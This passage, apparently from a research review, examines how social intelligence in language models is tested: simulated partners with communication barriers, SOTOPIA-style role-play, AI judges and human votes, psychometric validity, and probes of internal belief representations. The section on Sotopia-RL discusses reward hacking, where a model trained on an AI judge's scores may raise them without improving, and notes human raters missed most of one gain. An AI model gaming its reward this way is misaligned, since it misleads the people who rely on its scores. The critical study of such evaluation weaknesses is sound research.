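A₁ is the difficult agent and A₂ is its partner. Each has a goal (g) and a character to play (p), and b is the difficulty, or "communication barrier". At each turn, an agent writes its next message based on the conversation so far, its goal and character, and a set of instructions. Only A₁'s instructions include b, so A₂ isn't told that anything is unusual. The conversation can last up to 20 turns.

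There are three barriers. A vague agent replaces names with words such as "it" and leaves thoughts unfinished. A culturally indirect agent says "We'll think about it" when it means no. An emotionally overwhelmed agent expresses its feelings instead of giving its partner the information it needs. The researchers ran 180 episodes with each barrier and 180 with no barrier. GPT-4o-mini played the agent with the barrier. GPT-4o scored how well the two agents understood each other's goals and intentions by the end, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

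| Partner | No barrier | Vague | Culturally indirect | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.56 | 1.76 | 2.41 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.45 | 1.91 | 2.45 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.30 | 2.42 | 3.02 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 8B | 3.54 | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.42 |

Vagueness did the most damage, lowering mutual understanding by 58% on average. A second score, for "unresolved confusion", also fell by about half. Lower scores are worse on this scale, where 5 means that no confusion remains.

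Progress towards the agents' goals declined less. GPT-4o-mini's goal-achievement score fell from 7.6 out of 10 to between 5.3 and 5.6, a loss of less than a third. An agent can evidently partly achieve its goal in a conversation that neither side has understood, so a test that measured only task success would miss much of the breakdown.

The researchers tried two remedies on the Qwen models. In one, they instructed the models to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase what the other agent had said. In the other, they trained the models on successful conversations by GPT-4o and then on their own best ones. The paper's table of these results appears to swap the two scores for Qwen3-4B, so the figures below switch them back.

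| Partner and barrier | Mutual understanding before | With the instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, vague | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, culturally indirect | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, emotional | 2.16 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, vague | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, culturally indirect | 3.02 | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, emotional | 2.64 | 2.39 | 2.46 |

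Neither remedy brought the models' scores close to those they achieved without a barrier, and both made Qwen3-4B perform worse with an emotional partner. Xuan and colleagues take this as evidence that models lack the skill to recognise what kind of communication problem they face and choose a suitable repair.

The design of the test makes that hard to establish. The difficult agent's instructions include ways to block understanding, such as withholding confirmation. If Leo asks "Alex from downstairs?" and Nadia, under similar instructions, says only that he knows who she means, Leo has made a good repair that fails because Nadia won't cooperate. Instructing an agent to ask more questions can't help much if the other agent is instructed not to answer them.

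The score also applies to the pair, since it measures whether both agents understand each other. A partner could work out what the difficult agent wants and still get a low score because the difficult agent ignored the partner's goal. In another check, Qwen2.5-7B played both parts, and mutual understanding with a vague agent was 2.47 instead of 1.91. Replacing the difficult agent therefore made more than twice as much difference as training the partner. The partner does affect the score, as Qwen3-4B did better than the other three models with every barrier, but the score can't separate the partner's skill from the difficult agent's stubbornness.

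No people took the partner's role, so nobody knows how a patient, skilful person would score. If people also averaged about 2 with the vague agent, the low scores would mainly show how severe the barrier was. The partner models were also small or old by February 2026, and a stronger model might handle the same conversations much better.

The measured drop in understanding also depends on the judge. When Llama 3.1 8B did the scoring, mutual understanding with a culturally indirect agent was 4.46, barely below its score of 4.53 without a barrier. Human ratings were much closer to GPT-4o's, which makes the large drops in GPT-4o's scores more believable. But the cultural barrier is still an odd way to represent cultural difference. SocialVeil treats one agent's style as the fault and the other's as normal, even though "We'll think about it" is a clear refusal to somebody who shares the convention.

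### Agents that work together

Both speakers in SocialVeil are language models. Language models also talk to one another when developers divide a task among several agents. Xuan and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, report that such teams don't always do better than a single agent. They link many of the problems to agents misunderstanding one another, making inconsistent assumptions about their roles, and losing information within and between rounds of conversation.

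One would expect such failures if agents treat each other as they treat users. In Rocca and colleagues' word game, the better-informed player often failed to allow for what the other player didn't know. An agent that makes this mistake when handing over a task will leave out something important. If the receiving agent tends to guess rather than ask, it will fill the gap with an assumption, and neither agent will have a reason to start a repair.

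A carefully designed handover can also help. Liu and colleagues placed a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, which the assistant answers without seeing its own earlier attempts. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful one-message versions. One rule is to take facts only from what the user has said.

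With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average score over the four tasks rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, closing about half, or slightly more, of the gap to its score when it received the original request in one message. An ordinary memory tool, which stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%. The model's main problem was apparently failing to put together what the user had said correctly after its own wrong answers, rather than forgetting it.

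Laban and colleagues had tried the simpler method of repeating the user's earlier messages. Repeating all of them at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but developers can't use this method as it stands because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating them at every turn raised the score to only 65%, perhaps because the model's wrong answers were still in the conversation and misled it.

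The mediator avoids those wrong answers, but if it misreads the user, the assistant can't tell, because it sees only the rewritten request. The mediator also has instructions to produce only a complete request, so it can't ask the user about a missing fact.

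## Can simulated conversations and AI judges score social intelligence?

Unlike multiple-choice questions, simulated conversations test how an agent behaves when the other person replies. Researchers usually score the transcripts with an AI judge, a language model that rates the output of other models. AI judges seem able to tell successful conversations from failed ones, but they are much less reliable at choosing between two reasonable replies. Researchers now need that finer comparison because most models can hold a decent conversation.

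### Two characters with private goals

Many later interactive tests follow the pattern of *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which two agents play characters who share a situation but have different goals. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Characters who are friends, relatives or partners see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, while strangers see nothing.

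The agents interact in text for up to 20 turns. On each turn, an agent can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. GPT-4 drafted the 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and the researchers checked them. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which gives 450 tasks.

A judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions. To test whether GPT-4 could be the judge, the researchers also had people rate 200 of the conversations. The table gives the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, separately for characters played by models and by people.

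| Dimension | Range | Model playing | Person playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the private goal | 0 to 10 | .71 | .78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | .62 | .34 |
| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 | .56 | .49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | .45 | .27 |
| Gaining new knowledge | 0 to 10 | .33 | .19 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | .33 | .42 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | .22 | not given |

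GPT-4 was a fair substitute for human judges when scoring goals but a poor one when scoring secrets. Part of the reason may be that agents seldom gave secrets away, so every model averaged close to 0 on that scale, leaving little variation for raters to agree on. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score.

The overall SOTOPIA score is the plain average of the seven dimensions, even though their ranges differ. GPT-4 scored about 1.4 points higher on this average than MPT-30B, the weakest model tested. Goals and believability account for two-thirds of that lead, while secrets and social rules account for almost none.

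Zhou and colleagues also had people play the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for achieving its goals with a human partner, while people scored 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. This choice of tasks favored people, but the transcripts also show differences in strategy. When GPT-4 was a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened with that offer, so the price could only go up. People started at $400. They also used an average of 17 words per turn, compared with GPT-4's 46.

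### When one model writes both characters

SOTOPIA's agents have separate knowledge, but many simulations have used a single model to write the whole conversation. A team with the same lead author tested how much this matters. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran the SOTOPIA scenarios in three ways, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral:

- **Script:** one model knew everything about both characters and wrote all their lines.
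- **Separate agents:** each agent knew only its own side.
- **Mind readers:** the agents were separate but could see each other's goals and secrets.

Characters achieved their goals significantly better in the script and mind-reader versions than when agents had only their own knowledge.

The reason is clearest in a scenario where two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. A model writing a script can see both lists, so one character soon asks "do you know Jacob?", naming the friend they share. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between separate agents. Each separate agent saw only its own list, so it had to search by trying names or asking where people worked. The scripts leave out this search, which is the part of the task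 that requires social intelligence.

Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain why scripted conversations score higher than conversations between separate agents. In bargaining scenarios, "mind readers", agents that could see what the other side wanted, still did significantly worse than scripts. A scriptwriter also controls what both characters decide. Scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. But a sale isn't always a success, since a buyer who can't get an acceptable price should walk away.

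The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and had it play separate characters again. It reached a deal 93% of the time, apparently because it had become more agreeable rather than better at bargaining. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, because it had learned to name a likely friend without any way of knowing who the mutual friend was. Yet people found its conversations as natural as the scripted ones.

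GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, and newer ones would probably search and bargain better. The objection still applies, because a model that scripts both characters never has to find out what either one knows, however capable it is. Readers can't always tell which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town to learn how it produced its conversations, and they found that an early version used scripts.

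### Training agents on a judge's scores

Researchers soon began to use the judge's ratings to train agents as well as to test them, starting with *SOTOPIA-π* (2024). One difficulty is that a score of 8 for a whole conversation doesn't show which messages earned it. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every message had contributed:

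r = G × A

G is the score for the conversation, A is the message's contribution from 0 to 1, and r is its reward. In a conversation that scored 8, a message with a contribution of 0.5 has a reward of 4. The researchers calculated rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a second model to predict these rewards from the conversation so far, because the outcome isn't known when an agent chooses its next message.

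With this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 7.17 for goals on the hard scenarios, slightly more than GPT-4o's 6.97. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. The table compares the goal scores that GPT-4o and people gave to three versions of the small model.

| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
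| Rewards for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues argue that the model had not hacked its reward, because its lead held up with five AI judges, five partners and human raters. But rewarding goals message by message raised GPT-4o's and the human raters' scores by nearly 0.4 each, whereas adding the other two rewards raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and the human raters' by only 0.09. Unless that gap is due to chance, the human raters did not see most of the second improvement. Agreement among the five AI judges is weak evidence that it was real, because language models may share the same biases.

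An agent's score also depends on its conversation partner. In *SocialRL* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B agent trained with the Sotopia-RL method scored 6.92 on hard scenarios when its partner was an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B, but 4.34 when its partner was GPT-5.5. A version trained only to imitate example conversations scored 5.17 with the untrained copy and 5.11 with GPT-5.5. Which agent scores higher therefore depends on the partner, and a test with a single partner would miss this.

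A single SOTOPIA conversation also doesn't test whether agents remember earlier ones. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put the same characters through a long series of episodes, and every model they tested became less believable and worse at achieving its goals as the series went on. A better memory system helped, but the best agents still did significantly worse than people in scenarios that required understanding what had happened earlier.

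Newer models score near the top of the judge's scale, which leaves little room to measure improvement. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) reports goal ratings of 9.12 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 9.44 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9.61 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Two years of progress added only about half a point, so either the tasks were too easy or the judge was too generous to show the difference.

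### Asking people to vote

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied on human votes instead. Its SocialArena benchmark has 5,702 scenarios written by a Qwen model. In one, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets Jamie, a former colleague whose department is losing staff. Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m., and the model being tested has to reply as Alex. It first writes down, under set headings, what it infers about the characters' emotions, beliefs, intentions or other mental states. It then gives a reply of one to three sentences, which ends the conversation.

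Annotators compared anonymous replies from two models and marked one as better, both as good or both as poor, giving their reasons. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The researchers used 17,676 votes to rank 15 models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest ratings, which were similar. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

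A language model split the reasons annotators gave into 51,203 separate points, which the researchers grouped into 100 topics. Six of the ten most common topics concerned behaviour, such as settling a matter or calming a conflict. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations but fail to act on that understanding.

The number of critical comments doesn't show whether models fail more often at behaviour than at understanding. Suppose annotators comment on the behaviour in 100 replies and criticise 60, but comment on the understanding in only 20 and criticise 16. Behaviour then attracts nearly four times as many complaints, but its failure rate is 60%, compared with 80% for understanding. The guidelines also steered annotators towards behaviour, because a correct inference counted as better only if it led to a better reply. Comments on the models' understanding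 were also overwhelmingly negative, which doesn't fit the claim that models read the situation well.

A better test would count how many replies were poor even when the model had read the situation correctly. *SimpleToM* is stronger evidence for the same conclusion because it tested knowledge and behaviour on the same stories.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could replace their human annotators. Three experts labelled 152 comparisons and checked one another's work. Four AI judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the experts' labels 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 84% for human annotators. With four possible labels, random guessing would score 25%. But one label, "the second reply is better", made up 43.6% of all votes in the main study. If the 152 cases had a similar mix, always choosing that label would have done about as well as the AI judges.

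The human figure probably makes the task look easier than it is, because experts had settled the labels in advance. In the main study, all three annotators agreed on only 39% of comparisons, and two out of three agreed on another 53%, so any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. Exact matching is also strict, because it penalizes a judge as much for slightly preferring one of two good replies as for preferring the worse reply.

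### How a high correlation can hide poor judgment

In SocialVeil, the test with deliberately difficult partners, Xuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 for unresolved confusion and 0.79 for mutual understanding. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above, because a correlation across very different conversations can be high even when the judge can't tell similar ones apart.

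In an invented example, a person and an AI judge each rate eight conversations from 1 to 5, four with a partner who speaks clearly and four with one who speaks vaguely.

| Conversation | Partner | Person | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | Clear | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Clear | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Clear | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | Vague | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Vague | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Vague | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Vague | 2 | 1 |

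The correlation is 0.90 across all eight conversations but exactly zero within each group of four. The judge always rates a clear conversation above a vague one, as the person does. Among the clear conversations, the person prefers 3 and 4 to 1 and 2. The judge also rates 3 above 2, but it rates 1 above 4 and scores the other two pairs as ties. It is therefore no better than chance at picking the better of two clear conversations.

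SocialVeil's data show a similar pattern. The correlations come from 120 conversations, 30 with no communication barrier and 30 with each of three barriers. On the confusion scale, where 5 means no confusion remains, people's ratings averaged 3.74 without a barrier and between 1.45 and 1.94 with one. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 3.94 without a barrier and between 1.54 and 1.67 with one. A rough calculation from these averages and their confidence intervals suggests that the differences between conditions would produce a correlation of 0.65 to 0.7 even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated within each condition. An overall correlation of 0.80 would require a correlation of only about 0.4 within conditions.

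SocialArena's annotators compared two replies to the same scenario, usually from capable models, which is more like choosing between conversations 3 and 4. The studies also used different judges and kinds of task, so pooling may not explain the whole gap between their results.

The same caution applies to SOTOPIA's correlation of .71 for goals, since its conversations involved models whose average goal scores ranged from 4.1 to 7.6. Yu and colleagues' figures are more reassuring. They found correlations of .67 to .87 between GPT-4o's scores and people's for one trained model at a time, so differences between models can't explain the agreement, though differences in scenario difficulty might. It is therefore reasonable to use an AI judge to test whether a barrier ruins a conversation. But when two leading models' scores differ by a few tenths of a point, the difference means little without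 evidence that the judge agrees with people on equally close cases.

### What each method controls and loses

| Method | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Everyone gets the same questions and answer key. | Nobody has to think of a reply or deal with its effects. |
| Simulated partner | Every agent can face the same character with the same goal. | The partner may not react as a person would. |
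| AI judge | One judge can apply the same instructions to thousands of conversations. | It may miss small differences and share the tastes of the models it scores. |
| Human votes | People can react to replies that no test builder foresaw. | Voters often disagree, and they are usually onlookers. |

A test that combines methods can have the weaknesses of each. In SAGE, the model that plays the distressed person also produces the score, so any mistake it makes about people affects both the conversation and the score. Using human voters avoids this problem, but they may favor flattery and are expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on annotators and still limited the test to single replies, partly because whole conversations would have cost more.

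Multiple choice is the best method for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a colleague has seen an email. It becomes less useful as the number of good replies grows, so researchers then turn to judges and votes.

### Scoring what actually happened

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing tasks with an outcome that anyone can check. *SocialGym* (2026) does this with social games that have winners and losers. An AI judge also rated the players on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. In 15,501 pairs of players with different results, the judge rated the more successful player higher 92.5% of the time. The transcript included the results, which makes this agreement less impressive. Without the goal dimension, the figure was still 81%. The winners may have been more believable and better at building relationships, or knowing who had won may have influenced the judge's other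 ratings.

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, used real outcomes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers chose 200 threads in which the poster replied to two people but gave a delta to only one. Models read the post and both comments, and picked a winner by rating how persuasive each comment was.

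The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, picked the comment that had earned the delta 76% of the time. Three computer science students each judged 20 threads and scored 40%, 65% and 75%. But always choosing the longer comment would score 65.5%, better than the students' average of 60%.

The model did more than pick the longer comment. When the researchers removed the 33 threads in which the winning comment was longest relative to its rival, the model's score fell to 71%. The score from always picking the longer comment would fall to a calculated 59%, so the model's lead over that rule grew slightly. Some of the model's success could still come from having seen these public threads during training.

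A second task used the same threads to test understanding. Models had to predict the belief, emotion and intent in the poster's next reply, choosing from four options for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 83% for belief, 80.5% for intent and 59% for emotion. The answer key is weaker evidence than a delta, which is the poster's own report of a changed mind, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the key after reading the reply and nobody asked posters how they felt. The three students later checked a sample, also with the reply in view, and agreed with one another less about emotions than about beliefs or intents.

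*PERSO* also tests the ability to choose between two existing comments, not the ability to write a persuasive one. The winning comment needed more upvotes from other readers than its rival, a rule Zamani and colleagues added so that the winning argument would have wider support. The rule also excludes arguments that persuaded the poster but not most readers, where understanding one particular person would matter most.

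## Do the tests measure the same abilities in models as in people?

There is little evidence that tests of social intelligence measure the same abilities in language models as in people. Researchers have studied this most closely with personality questionnaires, where models' answers differed mostly for reasons other than personality. Ability tests should do better because they have right answers, but a model can answer correctly without using the ability being tested.

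When someone passes the test about Vicki's violin, psychologists assume that they worked out the answer by thinking about what Vicki saw, and that they could also cope with other people's mistaken beliefs outside the test. For a model's score to mean the same thing, its answers to different questions have to be related in the way people's answers are, the model has to reach them by a relevant process, and the score has to generalise to other tasks that need the ability.

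### When questions work differently

A test has measurement invariance if its questions work the same way in different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain the idea with a simple model of how an ability produces an answer:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on question i, and ξ is the ability. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the score depends on the ability, αᵢ is how easy the question is regardless of ability, and εᵢ is noise. In the strictest form of invariance, a person and a model with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score on every question. One weaker form requires only that the same questions group together for people and models, and another also requires equal loadings.

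LLaMA2's high score on the faux pas stories shows why loadings matter. If the model assumed ignorance, as Strachan and colleagues suspected, its score would not have depended on how well it tracked what the speaker knew, so the questions' loading on that ability would have been about zero. The same questions might still have a high loading in people.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Average answers to these two kinds of statement correlated at −.82 in people but +.68 in models, so models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with its opposite. Five models gave the same number for every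 statement. The researchers attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% in people. This tendency was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

This is another reason to distrust emotional intelligence questionnaires that ask models to describe themselves. It matters less for tests like the STEU, where the options are different emotions and a tester can shuffle them.

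Even models that imitate particular people don't fully reproduce how people's answers to different questions relate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real survey respondents and had them answer personality questions as those people. On the first questionnaire, answers from the model Gemma 4 31B reproduced the grouping of the questions into five traits. But the loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to a trait, didn't fully match in any comparison between people and models on that questionnaire, and they differed significantly for more than half of the questions.

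*AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared four models with people on questions about three constructs and found that all five sets of answers met a common criterion for discriminant validity. This criterion requires each construct to be more closely related to its own questions than to the other constructs. The result shows that the models' answers distinguished the three constructs, but not that the constructs were the same as in people. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both met the criterion, even though the correlation between one pair of constructs was .23 in GPT-3.5 and .54 in GPT-4o.

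### Separating an ability from the format of the test

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can show whether scores depend more on the ability or on the test format. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests 50 models on perspective-taking, emotion reading and repairing misunderstandings, using both multiple choice and dialogue. In the multiple-choice test of repair, Nadia asks Leo to give the spare keys to Alex, but they know more than one Alex, and the model chooses among four replies for Leo. In the dialogue version, the model plays Leo and gets credit for finding out which Alex she means before handing over the keys.

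The table gives the correlations between the six scores, with those for the same ability in bold.

| | Perspective, choice | Emotion, choice | Repair, choice | Perspective, dialogue | Emotion, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, choice | .70 | | | | |
| Repair, choice | .65 | .68 | | | |
| Perspective, dialogue | **.35** | .25 | .20 | | |
| Emotion, dialogue | .25 | **.30** | .25 | .60 | |
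| Repair, dialogue | .20 | .25 | **.35** | .62 | .58 |

A model's multiple-choice score for repair correlates more strongly with its multiple-choice score for emotion (.68) than with its score for repair in dialogue (.35). The multiple-choice scores correlate mostly because the tests share a format. If the abilities mattered more than the format, the bold numbers would be the highest in the table. The multiple-choice scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the three abilities form a general social intelligence.

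The researcher could fill in the same table for people. If the bold numbers were around .60 for people and .30 for models, the same written test score would be a reasonable guide to how a person handles a conversation but a poor guide to how a model does.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks, testing whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. Two recent tests of social and emotional ability show why such checks are hard to do unless the designers plan for them.

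### Eleven abilities in one format

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 11 social abilities, built with the help of 23 experts. Each of its 137 Chinese-language questions describes a situation, and the test-taker ranks three possible responses from best to worst. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would score about 17%. Five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75%, while 14 university-educated Chinese adults averaged 70%.

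| Ability | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Using emotional information | 96% | 83% |
| Social responsibility | 90% | 73% |
| Understanding unspoken needs and feelings | 81% | 82% |
| Staying consistent in role and style | 72% | 58% |
| Communication | 43% | 52% |

Every model scored lowest on communication, the only ability on which people clearly did better than the models. Qi and colleagues conclude that the models are consistently weak at communication, especially in conversations with several turns.

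Each model took the test three times, and the main comparison treats these 15 runs as 15 test-takers. But three runs of one model are no more independent than three attempts by one person. If each model is counted once, using its average score, a rough calculation from the published scores gives about a 3% chance of an overall gap this large if models and people were really equal, compared with less than 0.1% when every run is counted separately. For communication, the chance is about 6%, so the evidence of a weakness there is suggestive at best.

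The communication score also depends on only 12 questions, so the nine-point gap between models and people amounts to about one question. Those 12 questions cover six narrower skills, or two each on average. Claude Opus 4.7 got all the multi-turn communication questions right and Qwen3.6-plus got none, while the reverse was true for nonverbal communication. Qi and colleagues think the skills are unevenly developed across model families, but one or two odd questions could produce the same pattern.

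People did worst on communication too, which suggests that some of these questions are hard or have debatable answers. The evaluators who reviewed the test rated the communication questions lowest on average for clear wording and a stable answer, although the rating was still 4.0 out of 5.

One mistake does look like a real failure of social judgment. A question about a first meeting included the option of bowing at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked it worst, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second. GPT-5.5 explained the bow as an expression of politeness, whereas a person who pictures it sees that it is absurd.

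A few of the abilities also seem to have been designed with AI in mind. Social responsibility includes explaining one's reasoning so that humans can understand an AI's decisions, and consistency means keeping a stable role and style. People therefore took a test partly written for AI, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Without these two abilities, the models' overall lead would shrink from nearly five percentage points to about two and a half.

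*NICE*'s questions on multi-turn communication are written scenarios with responses to rank, so test-takers never have to respond to the other person's next message. The answer key also reflects Chinese norms, as the researchers acknowledge. The main limitation is that *NICE* measures every ability in the same format, so it fills in only one part of the matrix. It can't show whether a model that ranks responses badly would also communicate badly.

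### Knowing about feelings and writing a reply

The difficult questions about hidden emotions come from FACET, a test by Lv and colleagues that uses two formats. In the perception and cognition parts, models choose from fixed answers. In the interaction part, they write a reply to somebody with a problem, and an AI judge ranks the replies by comparing them in pairs.

| Model | Fixed answers, Chinese | Interaction rank, Chinese | Fixed answers, English | Interaction rank, English |
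|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 3rd | 57% | 7th |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 9th | 54% | 8th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 4th | 44% | 2nd |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 1st | 50% | 5th |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 2nd | 47% | 1st |

GPT-5 did well on the questions with fixed answers but ranked last of nine models for its replies in Chinese. In one case, a woman had prepared a candlelit dinner for her anniversary, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Doubao's reply pointed out that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

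Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models is fragmented across perception, cognition and interaction. *AttuneBench* also found that models' rankings on different emotional skills were largely independent. In FACET, the rank correlation between fixed-answer and interaction scores, calculated from the published averages, is about −.3 in both languages. With only nine models, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that models that score higher on fixed-answer questions about feelings also write better replies.

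FACET never measures the same ability in both formats. It tests knowledge only with fixed-answer questions, and interaction only with written replies scored by an AI judge. The two sets of scores could therefore differ because the abilities are separate, or because multiple choice and judged writing reward different things. In the invented matrix, this would be like having only the comparison between emotion measured by multiple choice and repair measured in dialogue.

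The judge's instructions make the second explanation plausible. They penalize long replies, starting at 500 Chinese characters or 300 English words, and the judge was also meant to mark down formulaic language. GPT-5's poor results in English came mainly from naturalness and from matching the user's emotional tone, where it ranked last. It ranked second for helping users regulate their emotions, a task that includes making practical suggestions. This looks more like an unsuitable style than a general inability to respond to feelings, and a company could probably change the style without teaching the model anything new about emotions.

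The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models being tested. It wasn't told which model had written each reply, and its own rankings of third and seventh don't suggest much favouritism. The researchers chose it partly because it agreed with psychologists about naturalness more than other models did, with a kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.43 for GPT-5. That is only moderate agreement, and naturalness was one of the qualities on which the models differed most. The interaction part also consists mostly of single replies, so it tests little of what happens in a conversation.

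### Is it just general ability?

The George Washington test failed partly because its scores followed verbal ability so closely. Tests for models may have the same problem. EQ-Bench, published by Paech in 2023, originally had models judge how strongly the characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. Its scores correlated strongly with general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues, however, concluded from SocialArena, their test based on human votes, that social and problem-solving ability are largely separate.

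The results may be less contradictory than they seem. Emotional and general scores should rise together in a group that ranges from tiny models to the best available, but diverge more among strong models. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill fairly well among schoolchildren but much less well in a professional team, where everyone is tall. The methods also differ, since EQ-Bench compared ratings with an answer key and SocialArena used people's preferences between replies.

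Sühr and colleagues also point out that benchmarks may correlate because larger models with more training data do better at almost everything. In the same way, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age. A strong correlation between an emotional test and a reasoning test therefore doesn't show that they measure one ability, and agreement between two emotional tests is weak evidence that either measures emotional intelligence.

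A fairer comparison would use models with similar general ability, such as o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished far apart on *HEART*. General ability probably helps a lot with social tests, and training in how to talk to people probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, but two models are too few to establish this.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so some researchers examine the activity inside the network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made videos, with written descriptions, of two characters moving between three rooms on a small grid in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*. A character who shuts a door can't see what happens on the other side. The researchers showed models these scenes with correct and incorrect statements about what a character believed, and recorded the activity of the attention heads,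 components that combine information from different parts of the input.

For each attention head, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell correct statements from incorrect ones using only that head's activity. Many heads in the middle and later layers contained enough information to do so. This information went beyond what was true in the scene, because when a character has a false belief, the correct statement about that belief doesn't match the facts.

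A probe can also find information that a model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction the probes had identified, and the models' scores improved. This is better evidence about how the models reach their answers than a score alone, because it shows that the activity affects them.

It is still unclear whether the activity represents a belief, because a model can succeed in this small world with a rule about closed doors. Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that the activity may also be part of a more general way of handling information that doesn't match the world. This way of handling information might be a good basis for part of perspective-taking, but it would need to work with less obvious clues than a door.

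Another approach is to watch an ability develop. A model that reasons about beliefs should first keep track of the facts. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using copies of two families of open models, Olmo 2 and Pythia, saved at many points during training. In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. They compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the".

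Only the two larger Olmo models learned to do better than chance on false beliefs during the main part of their training, and only when the last sentence contained a word such as "thinks". When the last sentence said instead that David looks for the wine, they did worse than chance. Later training improved the largest model's performance on this version. As expected, that model usually learned to identify where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned to identify where David thought it was.

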